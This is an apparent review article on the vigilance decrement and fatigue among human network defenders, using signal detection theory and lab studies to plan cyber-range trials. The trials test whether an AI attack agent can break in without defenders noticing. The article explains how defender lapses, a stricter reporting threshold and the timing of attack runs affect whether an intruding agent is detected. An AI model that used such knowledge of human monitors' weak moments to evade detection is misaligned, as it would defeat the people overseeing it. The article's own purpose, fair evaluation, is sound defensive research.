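# Fatigue and time-on-task decline in cyber defenders during long exercises

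## What can decline during a long watch

People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, traces the observation to radar operators in the Second World War. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of it in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, reports that the decline in those studies was clear after the first half hour.

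Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to keep working, and it can come from long hours, lost sleep or the time of day. It is broader than the vigilance decrement, which can appear within an hour even in someone who started work fully rested. A tired person can do badly from the first minute.

Both are relevant to people who monitor computer networks for intruders. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), an experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes their job. Detection software is designed to flag too much, because a slight change to an attack's code can defeat a rule that looks for an exact match, so people have to sort the real attacks from harmless look-alikes. They see few real attacks, have little control over when those arrive, and seldom learn the outcome of cases they pass on.

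### A live trial, from intrusion to score

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI agent (a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out its own steps) can break into a network without the defenders noticing. The organisers build a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines that behaves like a company's. Scripted users send mail and open files on it, so that an intruder has ordinary activity to hide in. Sensors on the machines raise an alert whenever activity matches a rule on a list. The defenders read the alerts, dismiss those they judge harmless and escalate the rest, which means reporting a suspected intrusion and perhaps disconnecting a machine. The organisers start the agent without telling the defenders when. Each attempt, from start to stop, is called an attack run.

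For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues built a range with 37 virtual machines, simulated office workers and an automated attacker that chose its moves using machine-learning models and heuristics. Each run lasted two hours, roughly the time the attacker needed to reach its goals unopposed. The main subjects were automated defenders, but five people with experience in log analysis did the same task, using a dashboard of alerts and a web form that let them either power off a machine or block its traffic to the rest of the network. With no attacker present, adding the simulated workers raised the rate of false alerts per time step, for each type of attack step, from 1.7% to 3.3%.

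That study scored defenders by cost, adding the damage from the intrusion to the disruption from the defence. Cost is reasonable to measure, but it does not show whether a person noticed the attacker. Against one configuration of the attacker, a policy of doing nothing had an average cost of 2,883, while the three human defenders who faced that configuration averaged 2,956. A trial about detection needs a simpler outcome. A run counts as caught if a defender reports, before the run stops, an event that the run caused, and as missed otherwise. The attacker's own activity log, which Nyberg and colleagues kept outside the attacked network, shows which events the run caused.

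The other outcome is how long detection took. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an experiment in which both attacker and defender were AI systems, measures the time from the attacking agent's first observable action to the first detection event, which can be an alert, a log entry or a defensive action. With human defenders, organisers need to record both the alert time and the escalation time, because only the escalation time can reveal a tired defender. If a sensor raises an alert at 14:05 and the defender escalates it at 14:47, the alert shows that the rule worked, and the defender took another 42 minutes to escalate it. A run in which the attack is never detected gives only a lower limit on the detection time.

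The attacker's pace also affects measured performance. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of automated defence, attackers pause between consecutive actions for a set dwell time, which was 1, 15 or 30 seconds in three of its scenarios. A shorter dwell time gives the defence less time to respond. If dwell time varies between morning and evening runs, its effect can be mistaken for a change in the defenders.

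Other published tests each lack part of the design. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alerts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) used a live company network, but the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved actions they would otherwise have stopped. In *AEGIS* (2026), human participants at a 2025 cyber defence exercise faced attack scenarios that a language model had helped generate, and the evaluation relied on their ratings of the scenarios for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. So most of the numbers on human detection have to come from other sources, largely psychology.

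Defenders' hours matter because a run can outlast a working shift. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which set AI attackers against AI defenders, the time to compromise one network rose from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes when an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model defended it. Nyberg and colleagues could restore their virtual machines to the same saved state before each run, but organisers cannot do the same with people.

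### Five clocks

"Late in the watch" can mean at least five things, and people often run them together.

Time on task is how long the defender has been monitoring without a break. Time on shift is the time since the working period began, including breaks. Time awake is the time since the defender last slept. Time of day is the clock time, which matters because alertness follows a daily rhythm. Day of the exercise is counted from the exercise's opening and is a proxy for whatever builds up across days, such as the effects of short nights, practice with the tools and familiarity with the network.

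For example, a defender might work an eight-hour shift that starts at 14:00. On day 3 of the exercise she wakes at 06:30. She has a short break from 15:30 to 15:50, a meal from 17:30 to 18:10 and another break from 20:00 to 20:20. After a late night she wakes at 09:00 on day 4.

| Time of day | Day of exercise | Time on task | Time on shift | Time awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | 3 | 10 min | 10 min | 7 h 40 min |
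| 17:25 | 3 | 1 h 35 min | 3 h 25 min | 10 h 55 min |
| 20:30 | 3 | 10 min | 6 h 30 min | 14 h |
| 14:10 | 4 | 10 min | 10 min | 5 h 10 min |

At 20:30 on day 3, all five readings differ. Judged by time on task, she is as fresh as she was at 14:10, although the other four readings place her well into a long evening. Mackworth found that a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decrement, which is a reason to restart the count of time on task after a rest, but not the count of time awake.

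During a defender's shift, time on shift, time awake and time of day advance together, so it is impossible to tell from a single shift which of them caused a change. To separate their effects, organisers need to include defenders who start at different hours or slept differently, and record when each one woke.

The evidence is very uneven across the five. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, note that laboratory vigilance sessions typically last 30 to 60 minutes. They leave open whether the results apply to offices, where work is heavier and more varied than a dull laboratory task. Sawyer and colleagues' session lasted 40 minutes. Such results concern time on task and provide little evidence about the other clocks.

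### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring what declines requires counting events, which are the items a defender must judge, such as alerts, log lines or rows on a display. A critical signal is an event the defender should report, such as an alert caused by a real intrusion. The event rate is the number of events per minute, and the signal probability is the share of events that are critical signals. In an experiment by Sawyer and colleagues, volunteers saw 8 or 16 updates a minute, of which 5% or 20% held a critical signal. The researchers thought the true share in network defence was probably well under 5%, but used higher shares because they needed enough signals to compare groups.

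Each judgement then has one of four outcomes. Reporting a critical signal is a hit, and not reporting it is a miss. Reporting a harmless event is a false alarm, and not reporting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of critical signals that the defender reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless events reported. Because there are so many harmless events, even a tiny F can mean a large number of false alarms.

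Hit rate alone is a poor measure of performance, because a defender who escalates every event has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s and 1960s, addresses this by assuming that every event produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. Critical signals produce more evidence on average than harmless events, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The observer reports any event whose evidence exceeds a chosen threshold. Performance therefore depends on how far apart the distributions are and where the threshold is set.

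Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a formula for each:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.01) is −2.33, where the minus sign means below the middle.

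Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. A person with a d' of zero cannot tell critical signals from harmless events, and larger values mean better discrimination. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the person needs a lot of evidence before reporting, and a negative c means that the person reports readily. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, an observer with a hit rate of 0.933 and a false-alarm rate of 0.309 has a d' of 2.0, which is decent discrimination, and a c of −0.5, which is a low bar.

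The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption "particularly suspect". Researchers can test it if defenders grade their judgements, for instance by rating their confidence in each from 1 to 4, but not if they only report yes or no.

### One fall in hits, several meanings

In the experiment by Sawyer and colleagues, volunteers detected 80.21% of critical signals in the first ten minutes and 69.14% in the last ten, averaged over four conditions. The volunteers came from an air base and its surroundings and played the part of defenders, so these figures are an example, not an estimate for professionals. The table shows what may have happened, using rounded detection rates of 0.80 and 0.69 and an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.01 at the start.

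| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.80 | 0.010 | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| End, if sensitivity fell | 0.69 | 0.010 | 2.82 | 0.92 |
| End, if the bar rose | 0.69 | 0.004 | 3.15 | 1.08 |
| End, if attention came and went | 0.69 | 0.0086 | 2.88 | 0.94 |

If false alarms stay at 0.01, the defender has become worse at telling attacks from harmless events, and d' drops from 3.17 to 2.82. The value of c rises a little here too, which can mislead, because the unchanged false alarm rate shows that the defender's bar has not moved relative to the harmless events. The value rises because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moved when the curve for critical signals shifted towards the curve for harmless events.

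If false alarms fall to 0.004, d' hardly changes, from 3.17 to 3.15, while c rises from 0.74 to 1.08. The defender discriminates about as well as before but is more reluctant to report. This need not be a fault, because a defender who expected frequent attacks and finds few has good reason to require stronger evidence. Gawron gives the rule for the optimal threshold, which depends on how rare signals are and on the value of each outcome. If all four outcomes carry equal weight and 5% of events are critical signals, the defender should report only when the evidence is 19 times as likely to come from an intrusion as from something harmless. If one event in a thousand is critical, it must be 999 times as likely.

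The last row of the table covers lapses, moments when a person is not paying attention and misses even a clear signal. Laboratories often measure lapses with a simple reaction-time test, counting any response that takes half a second or longer as a lapse. *The vigilance decrement* describes this test as remarkably sensitive to lost sleep. A defender who is inattentive about 14% of the time, and otherwise unchanged, will have about 14% fewer hits and false alarms. The calculated d' will then be lower and c higher, although neither has changed while the defender is paying attention. The review makes the general point that a stretch without any responses is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

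The volunteers' data are not enough to determine which of these happened to them. False alarms came to less than 1% overall, and Sawyer and colleagues did not analyse them further. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) regard this as a general weakness of the usual vigilance tasks, which produce too few false alarms to estimate either measure reliably.

At 8 updates a minute with 5% critical signals, one person judges about 76 harmless events in ten minutes. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 predicts 0.76 false alarms and a rate of 0.004 predicts 0.30, so in either case the most likely count is zero. But d' can't be calculated from a count of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of critical signals and of harmless events, before dividing. With that correction,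 going from no false alarms to one, which a stray key press could cause, changes d' by 0.42. That is more than the whole fall in sensitivity in the table, which is 0.35.

The distinction affects which remedies will work. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they require stronger evidence before calling an item faulty, and that remedies for this would fail if sensitivity had dropped. The same should hold for defenders. Asking people to escalate doubtful cases can recover detections they would have missed through caution, but it also produces more false alarms. It does little for someone who can no longer tell attacks from harmless activity, and nothing for someone who is not looking. Researchers who study why detection falls have long disagreed about which cause dominates and on what kind of task.

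### What a missed run can mean

In a trial, d' measures how well a particular defender, at a particular moment, can distinguish the attacker's traces from the network's ordinary activity. A stealthier agent or a less alert defender lowers it, and the hit rate does not show which is responsible. Responses to harmless events are more informative. The agent did not cause these events, so a change in how a defender treats them over the day is evidence about the defender. That is a reason to record every dismissal and mistaken escalation, as well as the outcomes of the runs.

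Suppose an organiser tests two equally skilled agents, each of which causes a single alert per run, and the defenders' hit rate falls during the watch as in the example. The agent that attacks fresh defenders goes undetected in 20% of runs, and the agent that attacks at the end of the watch goes undetected in 31%. A reader of the results would attribute the 11-point difference to stealth, although it comes entirely from the timing of the runs. A dangerous agent can also look harmless if it always faces fresh defenders. The timing of runs therefore affects whether the test is fair, as the order of treatments does in any other experiment.

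Most runs would leave more than one trace. If each of three alerts gave the defender an independent chance, the share of missed runs would be 0.8% at the start and 3.0% at the end. Compared with a single alert, the gap in percentage points is smaller, but the ratio grows from about one and a half to nearly four. Assuming independence is optimistic, because three alerts that arrive within a minute reach the same person in the same state, and one lapse can make the defender miss them all. A high bar for responding also affects all three. The true share for such a run probably lies between the figures for a single alert and three independent ones, depending on how far apart in time the agent's traces fall.

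## Why detection falls with time on task

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines on long patrols. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring by armoured-vehicle crews and similar teams. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and N. H. Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

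Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, covering the same distance every second. Volunteers had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. There were 12 of these critical signals in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. Some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

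The National Academies report that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two hours. Shalev instead describes a drastic decline after the first half hour, with performance staying low from then on. In both accounts, the steepest decline came early.

Mackworth also ran two variations with a second task. In one, volunteers watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply after the only message, which came an hour in and urged them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth had warned the volunteers to expect more signals at that point. This had no effect. The telephone result is hard to explain if the volunteers had simply used up some resource, because a phone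 call wouldn't replenish it. They may have had a reserve they could draw on for a while, though, and the result comes from one message in one experiment.

Later work broadly confirmed the time course of the decline. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was static, detection fell only slightly, and almost all of the loss came within about 35 minutes. Losses were larger when people had to follow something moving or changing, which Teichner attributed to eye fatigue on top of any loss of attention. An alert stays still on a screen, so a defender's work is probably closer to the static case than to Mackworth's moving pointer.

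By Teichner's own criteria, none of the available studies was really acceptable. Few experimenters had established how well volunteers could detect the signal before the watch began, so it was hard to tell how far their detection had declined. Volunteers also got too little practice. Many studies averaged detection over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides its fastest changes.

### What makes the decline steeper

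The event rate has a large effect on detection. People detect signals more slowly and less accurately when events come faster, and their performance tends to decline more steeply over the watch. The National Academies give 5 and 30 events a minute as examples of slow and fast rates. Several teams, including the psychologist R. Parasuraman in 1979, found that performance was still worse at the faster rate when they equalised the probability that an event was a signal. They controlled for this probability because adding harmless events while keeping the number of signals fixed lowers it, which could have explained the effect.

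When events arrive at regular intervals, people can rest in the gaps. Experimenters found that people performed worse when irregular intervals removed those rests. Security alerts also arrive at irregular intervals.

Rare signals are harder to detect than frequent ones, and faint signals are harder to detect than strong ones. In one experiment with sound pulses, an abrupt increase in loudness midway through the session improved detection for the rest of it. Signals are also easier to detect the longer they last, up to about four seconds. This calls for care in applying the laboratory findings to defenders, because Mackworth's skip was over in a second but an alert can stay in a queue for hours. A moment of inattention may therefore only delay an escalation. If so, part of a defender's decline will appear as slower escalation, and counting misses will understate the decline.

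In Parasuraman's experiments, sensitivity fell when events came quickly and the task also loaded memory, as when an observer has to compare each event with a standard no longer on display. Defenders constantly make comparisons like this, for example when they judge whether a login at 03:00 is suspicious from what they remember of that user's habits.

In a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies from a 12-year period, J. E. See and colleagues found a substantial and consistent loss of sensitivity across types of task, according to *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* by Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues. See and colleagues distinguished sensory tasks, where signals differ from other events in a property such as brightness or size, from cognitive tasks, where they differ in what the symbols mean. Reading logs is mostly a cognitive task.

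The results for cognitive tasks are much less consistent. In a 1984 experiment by J. S. Warm and colleagues, people looked for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, and detected fewer as time went on. When the rule also required the digits to add up to between 4 and 14, detection gradually improved. Another group could not reproduce the improvement, and the 1995 meta-analysis suggested that it occurs only under very specific conditions.

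Studies conflict on how task complexity affects the decline in detection. In one experiment, where people monitored three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources and sessions of several hours, it declined little or not at all, but was far from perfect throughout. A steady detection rate in a security team would therefore not show that the team was doing well. Practice may partly explain the conflicting results. A. D. Fisk and W. Schneider trained people for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and it then held steady for the whole session. A defender who has seen the same alert many times could plausibly recognize it automatically, but is less likely to do so with an unfamiliar sequence of actions by an AI agent.

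### The rival explanations

According to resource depletion theory, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. As that capacity runs down, the defender becomes worse at telling attacks from harmless activity, especially when the queue is busy and each judgement is difficult. If the theory is right, rest and a lighter load should both help.

In 2015, D. R. Thomson, D. Besner and D. Smilek proposed an alternative, resource control theory. It holds that attentional capacity stays the same but control over it weakens, so more of it goes to thoughts unrelated to the task. This also predicts lower sensitivity, so a falling d' doesn't distinguish the two theories. They should differ in how quickly a defender can recover. If the capacity is still there, a good reason to concentrate should bring it back to the task at once, as Mackworth's telephone message seems to have done.

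The common-sense explanation is boredom, which one older theory describes as falling arousal. The evidence for this theory is mixed. Gawron lists findings in its favour: people with lower physiological arousal detect less, and both stimulants such as caffeine and loud sound reduce the decline in detection. But newly trained operators decline more than experienced ones, even though the new operators seem to be more motivated and more aroused. The theory also suggests that a quiet queue should be worse than a busy one, but experiments on event rate mostly found the reverse.

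People report that monitoring tasks take mental effort. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, participants rated their mental effort at an average of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claypoole and colleagues used a different questionnaire and got average mental demand ratings of 54 and 59 for two versions of their task. These ratings are evidence against the idea that people detect less over time because they have too little to do. They don't rule out boredom, since attending to something dull can take a lot of effort.

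The criterion explanation attributes the decline to changing expectations. Someone who has trained on frequent signals gradually learns that they are rare and asks for more evidence before reporting one. Gawron describes a version called the vicious circle hypothesis, in which a cautious observer reports fewer signals, concludes from this that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes even more cautious. Defenders who rarely hear how their cases turned out have little information to correct that estimate.

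Finally, lapses in attention may become more common, from distractions, daydreams or a few seconds of sleep. Detection then falls even though the defender's judgement between lapses is as good as ever.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a defender late in a watch. The entries are inferences from the theories, and nobody has measured them in defenders.

| Explanation | Obvious attacks | Doubtful attacks | False alarms | What should restore detection |
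|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Mostly caught | More missed | Steady or rising | Rest, or a slower queue |
| Weaker control over attention | Mostly caught, unless attention leaves entirely | More missed | Steady or rising | Rest, or a reason to try harder |
| Stricter criterion | Mostly caught | More missed | Falling | Learning that attacks are more common than expected |
| More lapses | Some missed, however clear | More missed | Usually falling slightly | Anything that returns attention to the screen |

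Several of these explanations could be true together, because depletion and weak control are proposed causes, while the criterion and lapses describe how a decision goes wrong. For example, weak control could cause mind wandering, which could cause lapses.

### Why lost sensitivity is hard to establish

When psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance, many found that false alarms fell along with hits. Calculated sensitivity (d') often stayed about the same while the criterion rose. The National Academies concluded that true losses of sensitivity seem restricted to very demanding conditions, such as weak signals, fast events and a load on memory. See and colleagues, however, reported a consistent loss across types of task.

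The main obstacle to settling this is the shortage of false alarms in vigilance experiments. It makes d' imprecise and can also make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a defender has a true d' of 4 throughout the watch but becomes more cautious, so that the hit rate drops from 0.80 to 0.69. The false-alarm rate must then drop too, from about 0.0008 to 0.0002. With 200 harmless events in each period, the expected number of false alarms is 0.16 early and 0.05 late, so the record will most likely contain none. The usual correction for a zero count gives both periods the same false-alarm rate, 0.5 out of 201. The calculated d' is then 3.65 early and 3.30 late, a fall of 0.35 even though the true d' stayed at 4.

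Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this kind of bias has misled the field, and called the evidence for a loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks "extremely weak". If they are right, the 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because pooling studies does not remove a bias that most of them share.

Researchers can get more false alarms by using weaker signals, but Teichner objected that this changes the original question, which was why people miss signals they would normally detect easily. Thomson and his colleagues instead added lures, harmless events that resemble signals. People saw a stream of words online and responded to four-legged animals, such as "cougar" or "squirrel". Most of the other words were not animals, such as "apple" or "phone", but in one version 10% of the words were other animals, such as "canary" or "lobster". For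 a defender, a lure would be an administrator running a legitimate script that looks like an intruder's.

Claypoole and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students, 67 on the standard version and 63 on the version with lures. The task took about 11 minutes. Hits declined unevenly, with some recovery towards the end in the lure version. False alarms to lures also declined, and the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity rose over the session, the opposite of what would be expected from depletion. In the original online study, one common index of sensitivity fell sharply but d' calculated from the lures did not, so the result was less clear.

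The same five researchers had criticised the lure design a year earlier. With lures, participants have to tell signals from lures, lures from ordinary words, and signals from ordinary words. Each distinction has its own sensitivity, so a single sensitivity score is hard to interpret. Adding lures also reduced hits on the real signals, so the lures did more than reveal hidden false alarms. The replication is good evidence that a criterion can become stricter within minutes, but weaker evidence that sensitivity generally does not decline.

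### What two recent experiments found

A laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has presented two experiments as conference posters, with different results. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of images, most lasting 0.8 seconds, and were asked to respond to those lasting 1.2 seconds, which made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. Across the three probabilities, detection fell over time, sensitivity (d') fell (slope −0.093) and the response criterion (c) rose (slope 0.052).

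Although d' fell and c rose, caution may not have changed, because c also rises when only sensitivity falls. Rearranging the formulas for d' and c gives z(F) = −d'/2 − c, where F is the false-alarm rate. With these slopes, z(F) changes by only about −0.006 per unit of time, so the false-alarm rate seems hardly to have changed while hits fell. A real loss of sensitivity would produce this pattern, but so would a stricter criterion if there were already almost no false alarms.

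In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) changed the task so that people had to answer "short" or "long" for every image. A failure to respond then counted as an omission, not as a decision that no signal was present, as it would have in the earlier task. Images lasted 1.64 seconds in 90% of trials and 2.04 seconds in the rest. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, hits and false alarms both fell. The criterion rose (slope 0.068, p < 0.001), while the change in sensitivity (d') was not statistically significant (slope −0.022, p = 0.26). Omissions became more common, but the researchers report that they did not drive the change in criterion.

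The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The slope of d' has a standard error of 0.020, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.02, which includes a modest decline. On the point estimates, the shift in criterion accounts for about 86% of the fall in z(H), and the d' slope accounts for the rest. The abstract gives no sample size, but it does show that detection can fall mainly because people become more cautious, in a task where failures to respond were visible.

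It is unclear why the two results differ. Only the 2025 experiment counted a missing response as "no", which lowers the calculated d' when participants lapse. That experiment also showed images about twice as fast, at roughly 70 a minute against 36, and Parasuraman's work suggests that sensitivity falls when events come quickly.

### Fitting lapses separately from judgement

A yes-or-no task produces two numbers per period, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. These two rates alone can't determine sensitivity, criterion and lapse rate separately. If people sometimes guess "yes" when inattentive, the rate of those guesses is a fourth unknown.

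Gyles and colleagues got around this by using events whose strength they knew exactly. Participants played the part of a cybersecurity officer and saw four three-digit numbers at a time, each standing for activity on one server. In a harmless event the numbers came from a bell curve centred on 490, and in a malicious one from a curve centred on 510. Both curves had a standard deviation of 20. A new set appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, and 20% of sets were malicious. The model of a "malicious" response was:

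P(yes) = (1 − φ) Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φπ

Here R is the average of the four numbers shown, κ is the cutoff above which the person reports an attack, and τ is the amount of random error in the person's estimate of R. The function Φ is the inverse of z and gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given position. φ is the lapse rate, and π is the chance that an inattentive person guesses "yes".

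The two kinds of error can be separated because an attentive person makes mistakes almost only when the average is close to the cutoff, while an inattentive person, who is ignoring the numbers, is as likely to be wrong about an obvious case as about a close one. To separate them with real alerts, organisers would need to know how obvious each alert was.

The analysis included 180 of the 200 people recruited online. Between the first and last four minutes, the lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, and the data were 28 times as likely if the rate had changed as if it had not. The chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse fell from 0.70 to 0.56. The odds were about nine to one against a change in the cutoff. Random error fell from 8.7 to 8.0, so attentive participants got slightly better at the task.

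These changes barely showed in the raw results. The hit rate changed by about one percentage point, with an interval that included zero. The reduction in error alone would have raised the hit rate by about one point, while the changes in lapses and guessing would have lowered it by about 1.4 points. A defender's detection rate can therefore look stable while they become more practised and less attentive.

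The average lapse rate was 6%. In an earlier study, people who were asked during a task what they were thinking about said they were off task on a similar share of occasions. This is consistent with mind wandering causing lapses, although the experiment could not show that it does.

Gyles and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity, which they consider inconsistent with depletion theory. This is fair evidence against a strong version of the theory, because 40 events a minute is fast. But all four numbers were on the screen together, so there was little to hold in memory, and 12 minutes may be too short for depletion to outweigh the benefits of practice. They also excluded 20 people whose d' was below 0.25 in any of the three four-minute periods. This removed people who had misunderstood the task, but it would also have removed anyone whose performance collapsed after a good start.

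As the researchers themselves say, the cutoff probably stayed stable because they had told participants that malicious activity averaged above 500 and normal activity below it. Participants therefore didn't have to work out where to set the cutoff, as real defenders must, since no one can give them such a number.

Two other experiments with digits had much larger declines. In one, signals made up at most 2% of events, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. In the other, signals made up at most 10% of events, and the hit rate fell by 10 points or more between 20-minute periods in several versions of the task. Signals made up 20% of events in the experiment by Gyles and colleagues. The tasks differed in other ways, so the rarity of signals may not explain the larger declines. But real intrusions are rarer than the signals in any of these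 experiments, so the Gyles experiment, which had the mildest decline, is the least like a defender's work in this respect.

### Which explanations remain

The stricter criterion has the broadest support, including the early work with signal detection theory, the lure experiment and the 2026 poster. Earlier studies that varied the strength of sensory signals, much as Gyles and colleagues varied their numbers, also attributed most of the fall in detection to it. Defenders have no fixed cutoff to follow and learn only from experience how often attacks occur, so one would expect their criterion to drift. Lapses seem to increase in most kinds of task, but the only direct estimate for a task like a defender's is an increase of two or three percentage points in 12 minutes.

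Defenders may still lose sensitivity when events come fast and they have to rely on memory, so this is more likely in a busy alert queue than a quiet one. The evidence here doesn't show whether depleted capacity or weaker control would be responsible, since both explanations predict the same scores. Boredom may well contribute to lapses, but it can't be the whole explanation if faster events make the decline worse.

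If the criterion drifts, rehearsals would also affect detection. The National Academies report that people who train on frequent signals later detect more than people who train on rare ones, whatever the frequency in the test. Gawron reports that training on frequent signals makes the decline steeper, and that keeping signals rare in training reduces the decline. These findings can both be true if frequent signals make people readier to report at first, and they then become more cautious when few signals appear. Detection could therefore fall over the first live watches of an exercise that opens with a day of practice attacks, even if the defenders are fully rested.

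## Detection over the first hour of simulated cyber monitoring

Few researchers have tested whether detection declines during network monitoring as it does in other vigilance experiments. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found three tasks that resembled work at a security console, all from the US Air Force. The same researchers have since built a fourth, and a separate experiment has tested how people cope with rare attacks in email. None of the monitoring sessions lasted longer than an hour.

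### Looking out for known addresses

Lindsey McIntire and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2013. Twenty people, whom Guidetti and colleagues describe as military and civilian cyber defenders, each did four 40-minute sessions. They memorised three suspicious combinations of an IP address, which identifies a machine on a network, and a port number, which identifies a service on that machine. They pressed a button whenever one of the combinations appeared, while also watching a graph of network traffic and responding in the same way if it rose above a red line. Detection fell over the session, and blinking and pupil size changed with it.

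This experiment shows little about how long an experienced analyst can keep judging alerts well, because the task required no training in cyber defence. The review therefore goes too far in citing it for the claim that even a fully trained, motivated and experienced analyst can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. The review also gives no detection rates for the experiment, so it is evidence that detection declines, but not of how much.

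Guidetti and colleagues doubt that the fall in detection was a true vigilance decrement, because they think the load on memory eased during the session, unlike in real work. But an easier task should have raised detection, so this can't explain the fall. Their more useful criticism is that McIntire and colleagues did not report results for the addresses and the graph separately, so it is unclear whether people forgot what they were looking for or stopped checking one half of the screen.

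Vincent Mancuso and colleagues published another task in 2015. Participants memorised a fictitious hacker's signature, which consisted of the method, size, source and destination of a transmission. They had to act on any traffic log that matched at least three of the four, and 20% of logs did. The display also coloured logs with three matches purple and logs with four red, so participants could do the whole task by colour without reading the logs, which few real alerts would allow. The review describes this design but reports no detection rates, so its account doesn't help to estimate the decline either.

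### Forty minutes of matching

The experiment by Sawyer and colleagues is the most useful one for estimating the size of the decline because they report a detection rate for every group in every ten-minute period. They presented it at a conference in 2014 and published it in full in 2016, so the two publications count as one result.

The 24 volunteers, 14 men and 10 women, each received $45. The paper lists good eyesight and no history of neurological problems as requirements, but not security experience.

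Volunteers watched two lists, one for the sources of network traffic and one for its destinations. Each list had six rows, each with a 12-digit IP address and a two-digit port number. At every update a new row appeared at the top of each list, the others moved down and the bottom one disappeared. The critical signal was a new row that exactly matched one of the five below it. Volunteers had three seconds to press the space bar. They trained for 15 minutes, during which a recorded voice told them about their hits, misses and false alarms, and then worked for 40 minutes without feedback.

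The researchers acknowledge that software could easily find such a match. They meant the task to represent a new kind of attack that defenders have to catch by eye until someone writes a rule for it. But these volunteers knew exactly what to look for, and someone facing a new attack usually doesn't. The task therefore tests whether people can keep making the same careful comparison more than whether they can keep judging ambiguous evidence.

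Six people worked in each combination of slow or fast updates (8 or 16 a minute) and rare or frequent signals (5% or 20% of updates). The paper reports detection as percentages, which can be converted to numbers of detections using the update rate, the share of signals and the group size. The result is a whole number in all 16 cases.

| Group of six people | Signals per period | 0–10 min | 10–20 min | 20–30 min | 30–40 min |
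|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 5% signals | 24 | 21 (87.5%) | 23 (95.8%) | 23 (95.8%) | 18 (75.0%) |
| Fast, 5% signals | 48 | 29 (60.4%) | 29 (60.4%) | 28 (58.3%) | 21 (43.8%) |
| Slow, 20% signals | 96 | 92 (95.8%) | 88 (91.7%) | 85 (88.5%) | 77 (80.2%) |
| Fast, 20% signals | 192 | 148 (77.1%) | 149 (77.6%) | 147 (76.6%) | 149 (77.6%) |
| Average of the four groups | | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 69.1% |

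On average, detection held steady for half an hour and then dropped by about 11 percentage points. The effect of time was statistically significant (p = 0.008). The researchers contrast this sudden drop with the more gradual decline in most vigilance tasks, and suggest that motivation kept performance up until the volunteers could no longer sustain it. However, detections in the group with slow updates and frequent signals fell in every period. Each group had only six people, so the shape of its curve is unreliable.

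The counts are smallest in the group with slow updates and rare signals, where each person had only four signals in ten minutes. Its detection rate fell from 87.5% to 75%, or from 21 detections to 18. Only two sets of scores give both the last period's mean of 75% and its standard error of 15.81. Either one person missed all four signals and two others missed one each, or two people missed three each and the other four missed none. So one or two people account for most or all of the group's misses in that period.

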